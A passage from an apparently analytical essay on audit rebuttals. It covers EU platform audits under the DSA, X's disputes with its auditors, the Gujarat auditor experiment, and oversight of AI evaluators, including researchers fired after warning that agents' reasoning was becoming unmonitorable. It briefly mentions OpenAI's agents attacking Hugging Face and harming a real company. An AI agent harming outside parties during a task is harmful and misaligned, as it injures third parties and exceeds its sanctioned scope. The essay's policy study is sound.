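The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*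 (2026).

Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence which account is right. The accounts are partly compatible, since an employee can break a rule about information and also annoy managers. The best test would be whether OpenAI had fired less outspoken employees for similar breaches, but it has not published this information. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a normal reason to withhold details from the press but hardly justifies withholding them from the three researchers. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them directly.

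Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But OpenAI included METR among the four evaluators it announced in November. Korbak was still dissatisfied. He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly retreating from it.

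Whatever the true reason for the dismissals, they make OpenAI's restrictions on staff contact more damaging. Employees who have seen a colleague lose his job, by his account for how he talked to an evaluator, will hesitate to approach one, especially if the evaluator must then involve the company. Evaluators can't publish what nobody dares to tell them, or even ask OpenAI to attest to it. Private interviews, which METR asked for in its October proposal, would help more with this problem than a narrower redaction right.

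## What replies do laws on AI and platform audits require?

Evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic have only the publication rights they negotiated. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, leaves much less to negotiation. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an outside audit every year, publish the report, and justify in writing any refusal to follow a recommendation. Companies published their first audits under the law at the end of 2024 and a second set in late 2025, which provide some evidence of how technology companies reply when they are required to.

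### How Article 37 works

The audit duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated them as very large. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the text of Article 37, which sets out these steps:

1. At least once a year, the platform hires an independent organisation to check whether it has met its duties under the DSA and any codes of conduct it has joined.
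2. The platform gives the auditor access to data and premises and answers its questions. It must not hamper the audit or unduly influence it.
3. The auditor writes a report with an opinion, which is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor also recommends specific measures and a timeframe for them.
4. Within one month of receiving the recommendations, the platform adopts an "audit implementation report" that sets out what it will do. If it won't follow a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

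The platform sends both reports to its national regulator and the Commission as soon as they are complete. It must publish them within three months of receiving the audit report, according to the European Commission's *Audit reports under Digital Services Act*.

Under Article 37, the auditor also can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

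The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets detailed rules for platform audits. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each obligation, and a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Before the audit, the auditor and the platform sign a contract that includes a procedure for settling disputes, and the auditor attaches the contract to the report.

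Article 37 does not provide for the platform to comment on a draft. The Commission's rules also prohibit platforms from influencing how the auditor forms its conclusions. The platform can supply documents and explanations during the audit, but it replies formally only after the auditor has finished.

A platform has more influence at the start of an audit than in its reply, because auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. A platform that sets an easy benchmark may never need to dispute a finding. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts these benchmarks among the useful disclosures in the first reports, because readers can at least see which standard the platform chose.

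### How X answered its auditor

The advisory firm FTI Consulting wrote the *Independent Audit* (2024) of the social network X, dated 27 August 2024. X replied exactly a month later in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), which goes through 37 obligations one by one and prints FTI's finding and recommendation above each reply.

X refused FTI's recommendations outright on at least 12 of the 37. It had carried out or promised changes on most of the others, such as repairing a faulty contact page. At least seven of FTI's conclusions were negative. X responded to three of these by agreeing to add information to its transparency reports (regular public accounts of how it moderates content). It refused to act on three others, which concerned age checks and risks to society.

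The seventh was about posts that are illegal in one EU country and possibly in others. FTI thought X should check whether such posts are illegal in the other countries too, but warned that this might conflict with several of X's other duties. FTI recommended that the Commission and the platforms discuss the problem, and X said it was available to do so.

The table sorts X's main objections by the types of dispute described earlier.

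| Subject | FTI's point | X's objection | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks (negative) | X accepts the age a user enters unless it has contrary evidence. | Few minors use X, and the law requires only proportionate measures. | Scope: choice of standard |
| Risk assessment (negative) | X had not shown that it assessed its risks robustly. | The Commission is investigating, and its reading of the law may differ. | Scope: choice of standard |
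| Risk reduction (negative) | X could not confirm that its safeguards reduce risk. | The same | Scope: choice of standard |
| Manipulative design | X needs a repeatable process for spotting it in new products. | The law does not require one, and X already has a process. | Scope, with a factual correction |
| Misuse of reporting tools (negative) | X's transparency report left out unfounded notices and complaints. | The November 2023 report had this information. | Factual correction |
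| Contact page | X should consider adding an e-mail address. | The existing form lets staff sort and answer cases faster. | Closest to resources |

In these objections, no platform blames a different cause. DSA auditors mainly assess whether the platform met a rule, so it gains little by explaining why it didn't and much more by showing that the rule means something else.

X made its most detailed argument about age checks. FTI had recommended stronger age verification and listed an industry standard, IEEE 2089.1, among the frameworks X could use. X replied that the standard allows platforms to collect extra personal data, while under the DSA they can't be required to collect such data to find out whether a user is a minor.

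X had a reasonable legal point, because FTI had written that X "must" use age verification tools. But FTI had offered the standard as an aid, and X replied as though FTI had tried to make it legally binding.

X's claim that very few of its account holders are minors is weaker. X gave no figure and did not explain how it counted them. If it relied on the ages users enter, its count has the fault FTI identified. For example, if 1 user in 100 enters an age under 18 and another 4 are minors who enter an adult age, X's records would show 1 per cent when the true share is 5 per cent.

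X also wanted to wait for official guidance. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that the Commission published its final guidelines on protecting minors on 14 July 2025, so that reason for delay applied for less than ten months.

X hardly disputed FTI's findings on risk. Its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" left some borderline posts up but showed them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy as a safeguard without also assessing the risks it might create. FTI also found that X judged its safeguards only by how much prohibited content they had missed and users had to report. X contested neither point and said it would wait for the Commission's decision. It used the same wording to refuse two recommendations about its public archive of advertisements.

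X had some reason to wait, since it might have had to redo the work if the Commission read the law differently from FTI. But FTI had also asked X to define the purpose of each safeguard and test whether it worked, which X would probably need to do under any sensible reading of a duty to reduce risk.

Under Article 37, a platform that refuses a recommendation must describe any alternative measures it has taken. X wrote "Not applicable" under alternative measures for 11 of its 12 outright refusals. For the other, on age checks, it said only that it was willing to adapt if circumstances or guidance changed. Article 37 seems to allow this, because the duty to describe alternative measures applies only if the platform has taken some.

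FTI made it easier for X to refuse some changes by grading inconsistently. Under the European Commission's rules, "positive with comments" means the auditor is satisfied the platform complied. FTI gave that grade to X's first risk assessment while calling X non-compliant for finishing it late. It gave the same grade to X's handling of complaints about high-profile accounts, although it said it had no evidence for a positive or negative finding. X then cited the positive grade as a reason not to change its process. FTI should have declined to give a conclusion, as it did on whether X had kept the documents behind its risk assessment.

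### What the Commission did next

The Commission began investigating X in December 2023 and reached preliminary findings in July 2024, a month before FTI's report. On 5 December 2025 it issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X for three breaches (EU Law Analysis, 2025). The breaches concerned X's paid blue checkmark, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data.

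X had warned that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's decision. They did conflict on the advertising archive, but FTI was more lenient than the Commission. FTI complained that the archive was too hard for ordinary users to search but still graded X "positive with comments", whereas the Commission found a breach. The Commission's decision on checkmarks does less to settle X's dispute with FTI over manipulative design, because FTI had asked for a process covering new products.

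When Albert (2025) reviewed the case in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, two weeks after the fine, X had been waiting almost 15 months for the Commission to decide whether the platform was assessing and reducing risks as the law requires. Albert points out that the Commission bases its decisions on its own legal findings, and that audits can only add to the evidence around them. The Commission may therefore decide a case without ruling on whether the auditor or the platform had the better argument.

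Outsiders can't easily judge for themselves either, because platforms may remove confidential material from the reports they publish. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* covers a complaint about an X risk assessment that X had partly censored. The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the European Commission had wrongly refused to consider whether it could release that particular report.

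### A new auditor, and no conclusion

X replaced its first auditor, FTI, with BDO for its second audit. Of the 19 services that had by then published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, according to Albert. In the first round, only FTI had given any platform a negative conclusion on assessing or reducing risks to society.

The European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms that includes BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, advises auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is already investigating. BDO followed that advice, so X, which had previously received negative conclusions on risk, received no conclusions on it.

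The group argues that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks the firms also fear legal trouble if their opinion later conflicts with the Commission's. Article 37 lets an auditor explain why it could not reach an opinion, but FTI reached one during the same investigation. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that the law permits the practice, and Albert wrote that the Commission had not yet formally addressed the question.

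X and its new auditor were therefore both waiting for the Commission. Under this approach, a platform under investigation avoids audit findings on the obligations the Commission suspects it has breached.

Albert presents the switch as an attempt to start again with a more deferential auditor. The timing fits that reading, but X could also have switched for ordinary reasons such as price. Other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. Brundage and colleagues want AI audits to use standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A narrower rule could require any new auditor to say whether each of its predecessor's negative findings still holds.

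### How common are negative opinions?

Negative opinions are normal under the DSA. In the first round, 18 of 19 audit reports, all except Wikipedia's, contained at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact (2026). In the second round, 19 of the 21 platforms that had published reports received a negative opinion. Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments.

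These totals make compliance look worse than it is, because one failure among dozens of obligations is enough for a negative opinion. KPMG (2026), which audits some of the platforms itself, counted individual conclusions instead:

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The shares add up to 100 per cent in each round, so they apparently exclude obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If an auditor gives 11 negative conclusions out of 100, and its successor withholds judgement on 5 of those 11, the negative share falls to 6 out of 95, or about 6 per cent, even if the platform changes nothing. X's switch of auditor affected its results in this way. The published percentages don't show how much of the overall improvement came from better compliance.

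Many first-round auditors also avoided disputes by asking only for better procedures. For example, platforms must carry out an extra risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on risk. Albert found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when this assessment is needed. A platform could have contested a finding that it had launched a particular feature without a required assessment.

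Companies accept small, specific findings fairly readily. Meta (2024) reported five findings across Facebook and Instagram where it had not fully met a requirement. It had fixed two and was working on the other three, which required more detail in its transparency report. X also agreed to most of the changes FTI wanted in its transparency reports. Changes like these, such as adding a table, are much easier to make than changes to how a platform recommends posts or checks its users' ages.

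### What laws on AI require

Goyal and colleagues see growing momentum behind compulsory AI audits and related assessments, citing laws in New York City, California and the EU. These laws differ greatly in what they would give a developer to respond to.

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias and to publish a summary of the results. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor score without breaking the audit rule and has no finding to accept or dispute.

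California's SB 53 covers developers of the most capable AI models. It requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to hire any. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues describe this term as narrowly defined, covering death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

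The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger that duty, even though it harmed a real company. Outsiders can normally examine and reject a developer's scope objection that "it was only a test", but SB 53 largely writes that objection into law.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that it classes as a systemic risk. The Commission can also evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's side. This protects the developer from an unfair penalty, but it is a reply to a regulator's case rather than a public exchange with an auditor. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models brings in independent external evaluators in many cases.

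Some US federal bills would make audits compulsory for frontier AI companies, but as of late November 2026 these were still proposals. In September, six technology companies pledged to work with an outside auditor as part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the pledge is voluntary. Working with an auditor doesn't commit a company to make the auditor's findings public or respond to them.

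### The missing answer from the auditor

The DSA sets stricter requirements for replies than much public-sector practice does. A platform has one month to respond to each recommendation and must publish its reasons for refusing any. A government department that partly agrees with GAO can give a much vaguer reply.

But Article 37 doesn't require the auditor to respond to those reasons. In the audit report that X (2025) published, BDO said that it had not examined X's implementation report and gave no assurance on it.

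Even a simple factual dispute can therefore stay open. FTI wrote that X's transparency report did not mention unfounded notices or complaints, and X replied that its November 2023 report covered them in a section on suspensions. One of them may have missed something, or they may have meant different reports. The California State Auditor would have addressed this in a numbered comment, but readers of the DSA reports have to check the old transparency report themselves.

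The existing timetable leaves time for such an answer. FTI reported on 27 August 2024, X replied on 27 September, and the deadline for publication was in late November. FTI would have had about two months to answer X's 12 refusals, and X could have published the report, its reply and FTI's answer together.

The harder problem is that the platform pays for the audit and chooses next year's auditor. A firm that publicly rebuts its client's reply may lose the client, a risk that GAO and the California State Auditor do not face. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies and policymakers urgently explore other ways to pay auditors, and propose a nonprofit body to hold auditors to government-approved standards. If that body also required auditors to publish responses to the companies' replies, a firm would lose less business by responding bluntly, because its competitors would have to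 respond too.

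## Does contesting findings make audits more accurate or weaker?

An auditor who lets an organisation contest a draft report will correct some mistakes and probably drop some sound findings. People who disagree about allowing rebuttals mostly disagree about how large these two effects are. Published reports can't settle this, because they omit the sound findings that auditors dropped.

### The case for rebuttal and the case against

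Brundage and colleagues treat correcting factual errors as part of an audit's rigour, along with using methods that others can reproduce. METR's miscount of Anthropic's employee survey shows why correction matters, because only Anthropic could correct it.

Defenders can also argue that the prospect of replies makes auditors more careful, because they know that the people with the test logs will read the draft. Counting corrections can't measure this benefit, since it occurs before anyone replies. But expecting a dispute may also make auditors timid, which could explain why many auditors under the EU's platform law asked only for better procedures.

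Allowing rebuttal may also win an organisation's cooperation, which matters when the auditor can't order it to change. Reichborn-Kjennerud (2015), in *Resistance to Control*, notes that several researchers, including Vanlandingham, see the auditor's independence as an obstacle to impact, because organisations use audits more when they have been involved in them. According to Desmedt, Morin and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of performance audit on the Administration*, Van Acker and colleagues similarly concluded from case studies in six European countries that auditors should work with the audited body and show more regard for its circumstances.

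A sceptic would reply that auditors can gain cooperation by asking for less. Justesen and Skærbæk, whom Reichborn-Kjennerud also cites, found that accountability pushes organisations to make changes, but they questioned whether the changes necessarily improved anything. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in 1997 that auditing can be a ritual that reassures people without having any real effect. He was criticising audit in general, not the right of reply, but a report that the auditor has negotiated until nobody objects to it would fit his description well.

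The objection gets more serious when the auditor needs the organisation's goodwill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, argue that an auditor whom the audited firm chooses and pays has an incentive to shade or falsify reports to keep the business. They also cite work by Bazerman and co-authors suggesting that people deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Such an auditor might sincerely come to find the client's objections convincing.

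Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency the companies paid plausibly had more business at stake.

Defenders can answer that this is an argument against dependent auditors, not against replies, since GAO can print an agency's hostile letter and keep the recommendation. That is partly right, but outside evaluators of AI companies are rarely as independent as GAO. A developer can withdraw access as well as money, and METR and Redwood Research said that worry about future invitations influenced their Hugging Face report, even though OpenAI wasn't paying them.

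Critics also worry about delay. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A developer given 30 days to comment, GAO's usual maximum, may be able to say truthfully that the model has changed since the test. A short deadline would solve this if the auditor, like GAO, can publish without waiting for late comments.

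Manufactured doubt is harder to deal with. Suppose the hypothetical software company answers a report containing 10 findings with 60 objections. Three are correct, and the other 57 are quibbles about wording and method. The auditor fixes the three mistakes, and the company tells the press the auditor has admitted errors. Readers who don't have time to read 60 objections may conclude the whole report is in dispute.

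Taking away the company's right to comment wouldn't prevent this, since the company could send the same 60 objections to the newspapers. The auditor would then lose the three good corrections and still face the other 57. It is better for the auditor to print numbered answers to the objections, as the California State Auditor does. A reader can then look up any five objections and quickly get a sense of how good the rest are.

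### One hundred draft findings

In this invented example, auditors draft 100 findings about a group of companies, and 85 are correct. After the companies reply, the auditors drop 9 of the 15 wrong findings. Independent auditors also drop 5 per cent of the correct findings, because mistaken arguments can be persuasive. Auditors who depend on the companies for access or income drop 30 per cent of the correct findings.

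| | Draft | Independent auditors | Dependent auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right findings | 85 | About 81 | 59 or 60 |
| Wrong findings | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Share of findings that are right | 85% | 93% | 91% |
| Right findings lost | None | About 4 | 25 or 26 |

The dependent auditors lose six times as many sound findings as the independent ones, yet their published findings are almost as accurate as the independent auditors' and more accurate than the draft. Each set of published findings contains six mistakes. A reader would need to check more than 2,000 published findings from each kind of auditor to have a good chance of telling the two apart by accuracy.

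The general rule is simple. If c is the share of wrong findings that the auditors drop and s is the share of right findings that they drop, then:

published accuracy = 85(1 − s) ÷ [85(1 − s) + 15(1 − c)]

This is higher than the draft's 85 per cent whenever s is smaller than c. Here c is 60 per cent, so the auditors could drop half of their sound findings and still publish reports that were 88 per cent accurate. Accuracy would fall back to 85 per cent only if they dropped 60 per cent of the sound findings, or 51 of them. An auditor's accuracy record is therefore almost useless for detecting whether sound findings were suppressed.

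Dropped findings show the difference much more clearly. Independent auditors drop about 13 findings, of which 4 are right, while dependent auditors drop 34 or 35, of which 25 or 26 are right. If an inspector drew 20 findings at random from a large pool of dropped ones, about 6 would be right if the auditors were independent and about 15 if they were dependent. A small sample is therefore enough to see the difference, but the inspector needs access to the drafts.

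Another study that Duflo and colleagues cite gives some evidence that such comparisons work in real cases. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one credit rating agency. The internal surveillance team judged a type of complex debt more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Knowing when the two teams disagreed would presumably have been useful to investors.

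Sound findings sometimes disappear for reasons other than pressure on the auditor. Desmedt and colleagues point out that organisations fix some problems during the audit, and the auditors then make no recommendation even though the audit has worked. An inspector would have to check whether the fault still existed when the auditor dropped the finding. Even if the fault had been fixed, the auditor might have done better to report it as fixed, since customers may want to know how long it had lasted.

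Whether removing wrong findings justifies losing sound ones depends on how much harm each mistake does. The independent auditors remove nine wrong findings and lose about four sound ones, which is worthwhile unless losing a sound finding does more than about twice as much harm as publishing a wrong one. The dependent auditors remove the same nine but lose 25 or 26 sound ones, which is worthwhile only if losing a sound finding does at most about a third as much harm as publishing a wrong one.

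For a safety audit, I would expect the balance to tip the other way in many cases.

 A company can rebut an unfair criticism in public, but nobody outside can act on a hazard they have never heard about.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how dependence on clients affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to hire and pay a private auditor. The auditor measures pollution in three seasons of the year and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

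An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify it for false reports, but nobody trusted the results. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), less than the cost of taking the samples. Industry went to court to end the audits, complaining that the regulator didn't follow up on the reports. The regulator seldom followed up because it thought the reports were inaccurate.

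In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random, randomly assigned each one an auditor, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

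Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had readings checked at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

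Under the old rules, about 44 per cent of the re-check readings exceeded a limit, while the auditors put the figure at between 15 and 16 per cent. The auditors' figures therefore left out roughly two-thirds of the violations, far more than the 30 per cent of findings that the dependent auditors lost in the invented example. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from attracting better auditors. This also partly answers the psychological argument about impartiality, because changing the incentives was enough to make auditors report more truthfully.

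About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A fall of that size in biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, compared with a legal limit of 30.

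This second result is less secure than the first because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap those readings, although they had good reasons to think the readings were genuine. The improvement came mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This pattern makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

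Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when pay for accuracy began, which hints that this pay mattered. But the researchers had not randomised the timing, and something else could have changed then. The higher fee alone probably doesn't explain the results. It gave auditors about 21,000 rupees more per audit on average, while the researchers estimated that measuring properly cost an extra 26,000. An auditor who only wanted money could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers.

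The experiment tested whether auditors report honestly when they no longer depend on the audited firm. It didn't vary whether plants had a right to comment, so the results can't show whether a reply makes a report better or worse. They do suggest that s, the share of true findings that an auditor gives up in the invented example, depends heavily on who picks and pays the auditor.

The direction of that result probably holds for AI developers, who also tend to choose their evaluators, but the 80 per cent figure does not apply to them. Many Gujarat auditors were selling reports for less than the cost of doing the work. Nothing suggests that AI evaluators do this, and some refuse developers' money.

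The remedies are harder to copy in AI. Random assignment was easy with hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and an evaluator who specialises in biological weapons can't readily replace one who studies deception. A funder could still choose at random among two or three qualified teams. Evaluators also depend more on each client. An audit team in Gujarat with the maximum of 15 plants a year would lose about 7 per cent of its work if it lost one client, while an evaluator that works with four AI developers would lose a quarter.

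Re-checking an AI audit also requires the developer's help. The engineering colleges could sample the same chimney again about ten days later, but an AI developer may have changed or retired the model by then. A second team could repeat the test only if the developer kept a copy of the exact version and let the team use it.

Of the experiment's results, the fall in pollution applies least to AI developers. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator cut off water or electricity to about one in ten plants in the sample, so plants had reason to fear an honest report. An AI developer that receives a bad evaluation may face bad publicity and awkward questions, but rarely a penalty that severe.

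### How public officials receive audits

Research on audited public bodies addresses rebuttal more directly, because these bodies can normally comment on the findings. Most of this research uses surveys, which measure what officials think of an audit better than whether the audit was right.

Morin (2014), in *Auditors General's impact on administrations*, sent a survey to 125 people in six Canadian administrations about the influence of audits between 2001 and 2011. Desmedt and colleagues, who used the same questionnaire in Belgium, summarise the Canadian findings as showing that the audits generally had a limited but noticeable effect, without radical changes. Morin had called the effect "slow and subtle" in earlier work.

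The Belgian results were similar. On average, officials rated the overall impact of the national Court of Audit's audits on management at 3.2 out of 7. They rated the recommendations higher, at 4.9 for being appropriate, realistic and applicable, though they gave 3.9 to the complaint that some were valid in theory but difficult to apply. The reports' strongest effect was stimulating reflection, which scored 4.7. They led less often to concrete steps such as reorganisations or changes in the law.

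Officials rated good communication with the auditors at 4.2 and the auditors' openness at 4.1 as factors that helped the audits have an effect. This gives limited support to the argument that dialogue wins cooperation. Only 47 of the 148 officials completed the questionnaire, and they came from organisations whose heads had agreed to take part and had chosen whom to put forward. They answered in 2014 about audits from 2005 to 2010. One of the researchers also worked for the Court, and the invitation did not mention this.

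In *Political Accountability and Performance Audit*, Reichborn-Kjennerud (2013) reports on a larger survey from Norway, in which most of the 353 civil servants found performance audits useful. Their views depended partly on whether they agreed with the auditors' criteria and assessments, and on whether the auditors had let them influence the process. Officials who felt that the auditors had taken their comments into account tended to think better of the audit.

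An official's satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, though. In the invented example, the companies would probably be happiest with the dependent auditors, who removed every wrong finding that the independent auditors removed, but also 21 more correct ones. Either kind of auditor could receive a high rating for "they listened to us".

Reichborn-Kjennerud later used survey answers from 217 civil servants in ministries and agencies to look more closely at who disliked the reports. About half rated the reports' quality as good to a large or very large extent. The odds of such a rating were 3.7 times higher for agency staff than for ministry staff, and 3.8 times higher for middle managers than for top executives. People who had been through three or more audits were more negative than those who had been through one.

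She doubts that ministries and executives are better judges of quality, since agencies know more about daily operations. But ministries and executives have to take the blame, whereas an agency may gain attention or money from a report that criticises conditions in its field. The result for top executives rests on only about two dozen people, but it is directly relevant to rebuttals because an organisation's official reply usually comes from the top, where people have the most to lose. Staff who know the facts better may have objected less.

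Officials may come to dislike frequent audits because of the extra work. Or the auditors may keep returning because the organisation has serious problems that its managers don't enjoy discussing. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Auditee Strategies* (Reichborn-Kjennerud, 2014) examined four Norwegian cases and concluded that audits have an impact when the audited organisation agrees with the conclusions. Agreement may lead managers to act, which would be a reason to discuss findings until both sides agree, but managers may also agree most readily with findings that call for changes they already wanted. The Belgian officials gave 4.4 out of 7 to the statement that audits had confirmed a need for change, and 3.7 to the statement that auditors had endorsed changes managers had made. An auditor who pursued agreement above all else might end up recommending the changes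 managers already wanted.

A survey in Estonia had similar results. *The Attribution Problem in Performance Measurement in the Public Sector* (Taro, 2016) summarises the survey, which Taro carried out with Raudla, Agu and Douglas among officials whose organisations the national audit office had audited between 2005 and 2012. The officials found the audits useful, although the audits did not often lead to specific changes in policy or practice. Taro had been an audit manager at that office, and she adapted the questionnaire for Estonia.

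Her thesis is mainly about a problem that affects all this research. When an organisation improves after an audit, it is hard to know how much the audit contributed. If the benefits agency restored its missing check a month after an auditor criticised its absence, the criticism may have been the reason, or a new director may have been planning the change since spring. GAO's 77 per cent implementation rate also can't show how many of the changes agencies would have made anyway.

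The Belgian and Norwegian surveys don't show whether the tone of a reply predicts what the organisation does next, because they asked officials for their opinions and did not match written responses against later re-checks. Researchers could usefully test this by sorting the replies to 200 old findings into those that offered evidence, those that only objected and those that accepted the finding, then checking which faults still existed two years later.

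Audited ministries also differ from AI developers in how much control they have over their auditors. Norway's audit office picks its own topics, and a ministry can't replace it with a friendlier one, so its auditors can listen sympathetically without risking next year's audit. An evaluator of an AI company who works just as hard to reach agreement may have less choice about doing so, and advice to be more collaborative could therefore do more damage in AI evaluations.

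AI evaluators have an advantage over government auditors because their findings can attract more publicity. According to *Performance audit and the importance of the debate*, most Norwegian audit reports get only moderate attention from the media and the parliamentary control committee, which makes direct dialogue with the ministries more important. Only 8 of the 47 Belgian respondents said that the press had covered their audit. A critical report on a leading AI model can reach newspapers around the world within hours, so evaluators have less need to win over the company before anything will change.

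### Who checks the auditors?

Outsiders can't inspect the findings that an auditor dropped, but a regulator of auditors could. The United States has had such a regulator for company accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of public companies under the oversight of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation. As Duflo and colleagues describe it, the board decides who may perform audits, conducts investigations and sets fines. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to be required to change auditors regularly, but the law did not include this requirement. Gujarat's experience suggests that changing auditors would not have been enough alone, since plants there had to do so every three years and still received false reports.

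Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body for AI auditors that would follow this model and could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund checks on audit quality and publish the results.

Such a body could make it riskier for an auditor to give in to a developer. At present, an evaluator that drops a sound finding keeps the developer's goodwill, and probably nobody else finds out. If an inspector might later read the draft, the developer's objection and the evaluator's reasons for accepting it, the evaluator could lose its accreditation for dropping the finding. The evaluator could also tell a developer that pressed too hard that it had to justify every deletion.

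The inspector would also have to let audit firms reply, which raises the same questions about the inspector's own findings. It could publish its criticism of a firm at once, or it could give the firm a fixed period to fix the problems and publish only those that remained. The second method gives the firm a strong reason to improve quickly, but it leaves the firm's clients and the public uninformed during that period.

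Suppose an inspector finds 10 faults in an AI evaluator's methods and allows 12 months for repairs. The evaluator fixes 8, and the inspector publishes the other 2. Readers can't distinguish this evaluator from one that started with only 2 faults, and they have relied on its reports for a year. The inspector could help readers tell the two apart by also publishing the original number of faults when the 12 months end. A year is also too long in AI, because a developer may release several models in that time based on the faulty evaluations. A few weeks would be easier to defend, with a longer period only where publishing the details would help an attacker.

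Results from company accounting would only partly apply to AI. Accountants follow detailed standards, so an inspector can say fairly definitely that an audit firm skipped a required step. AI evaluators have few agreed standards, so an inspector's criticism might often be only a difference of professional opinion. There are also so few evaluators that revoking one's accreditation could leave nobody qualified to do its work, which would make the threat of revocation less believable.

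### When does a reply help?

Contesting findings can make an audit more accurate only if the draft contains mistakes that the organisation can identify and prove. If 98 of 100 draft findings are right, and replies remove one of the two wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones, readers lose about five sound findings for every error corrected. Replies are more useful when the auditor is working in an unfamiliar field or has seen little of the evidence. AI evaluators are often in that position, so a developer's comments may be very useful to them. But an evaluator who has seen little of the evidence will also find it hard to tell whether the developer's correction is true. The correction should therefore come with supporting logs or documents, as GAO asks of the agencies it audits.

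The auditor must also be able to say no to the developer without losing anything important. Central payment would help, and so would longer contracts that a developer can't end because of a bad report. For example, a developer could promise access for three evaluations before the first one starts. The auditor would then have less to fear from publishing an unwelcome finding in the first report, though it might become more cautious again as the third evaluation ended.

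A company's right to correct an audit report should not let it delete statements from the report. Approval rights give the company full power to do this, and broad redaction rights give it partial power. If the company can only comment, it can still persuade the auditor to drop a finding, but the auditor makes the decision and can explain it.

Someone independent of both the auditor and the company should see what changed in the draft findings. The auditor could keep a dated list of draft findings and what happened to each, and an inspector could check a random sample of the dropped ones. Readers would need only the totals. Even "100 drafted, 9 dropped as wrong, 4 fixed, 87 published" would give them far more information than most reports do. Publishing every draft is unnecessary and would be unfair to a company that the auditor had wrongly accused. However, an auditor who wanted to hide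 something could leave it off the list from the start.

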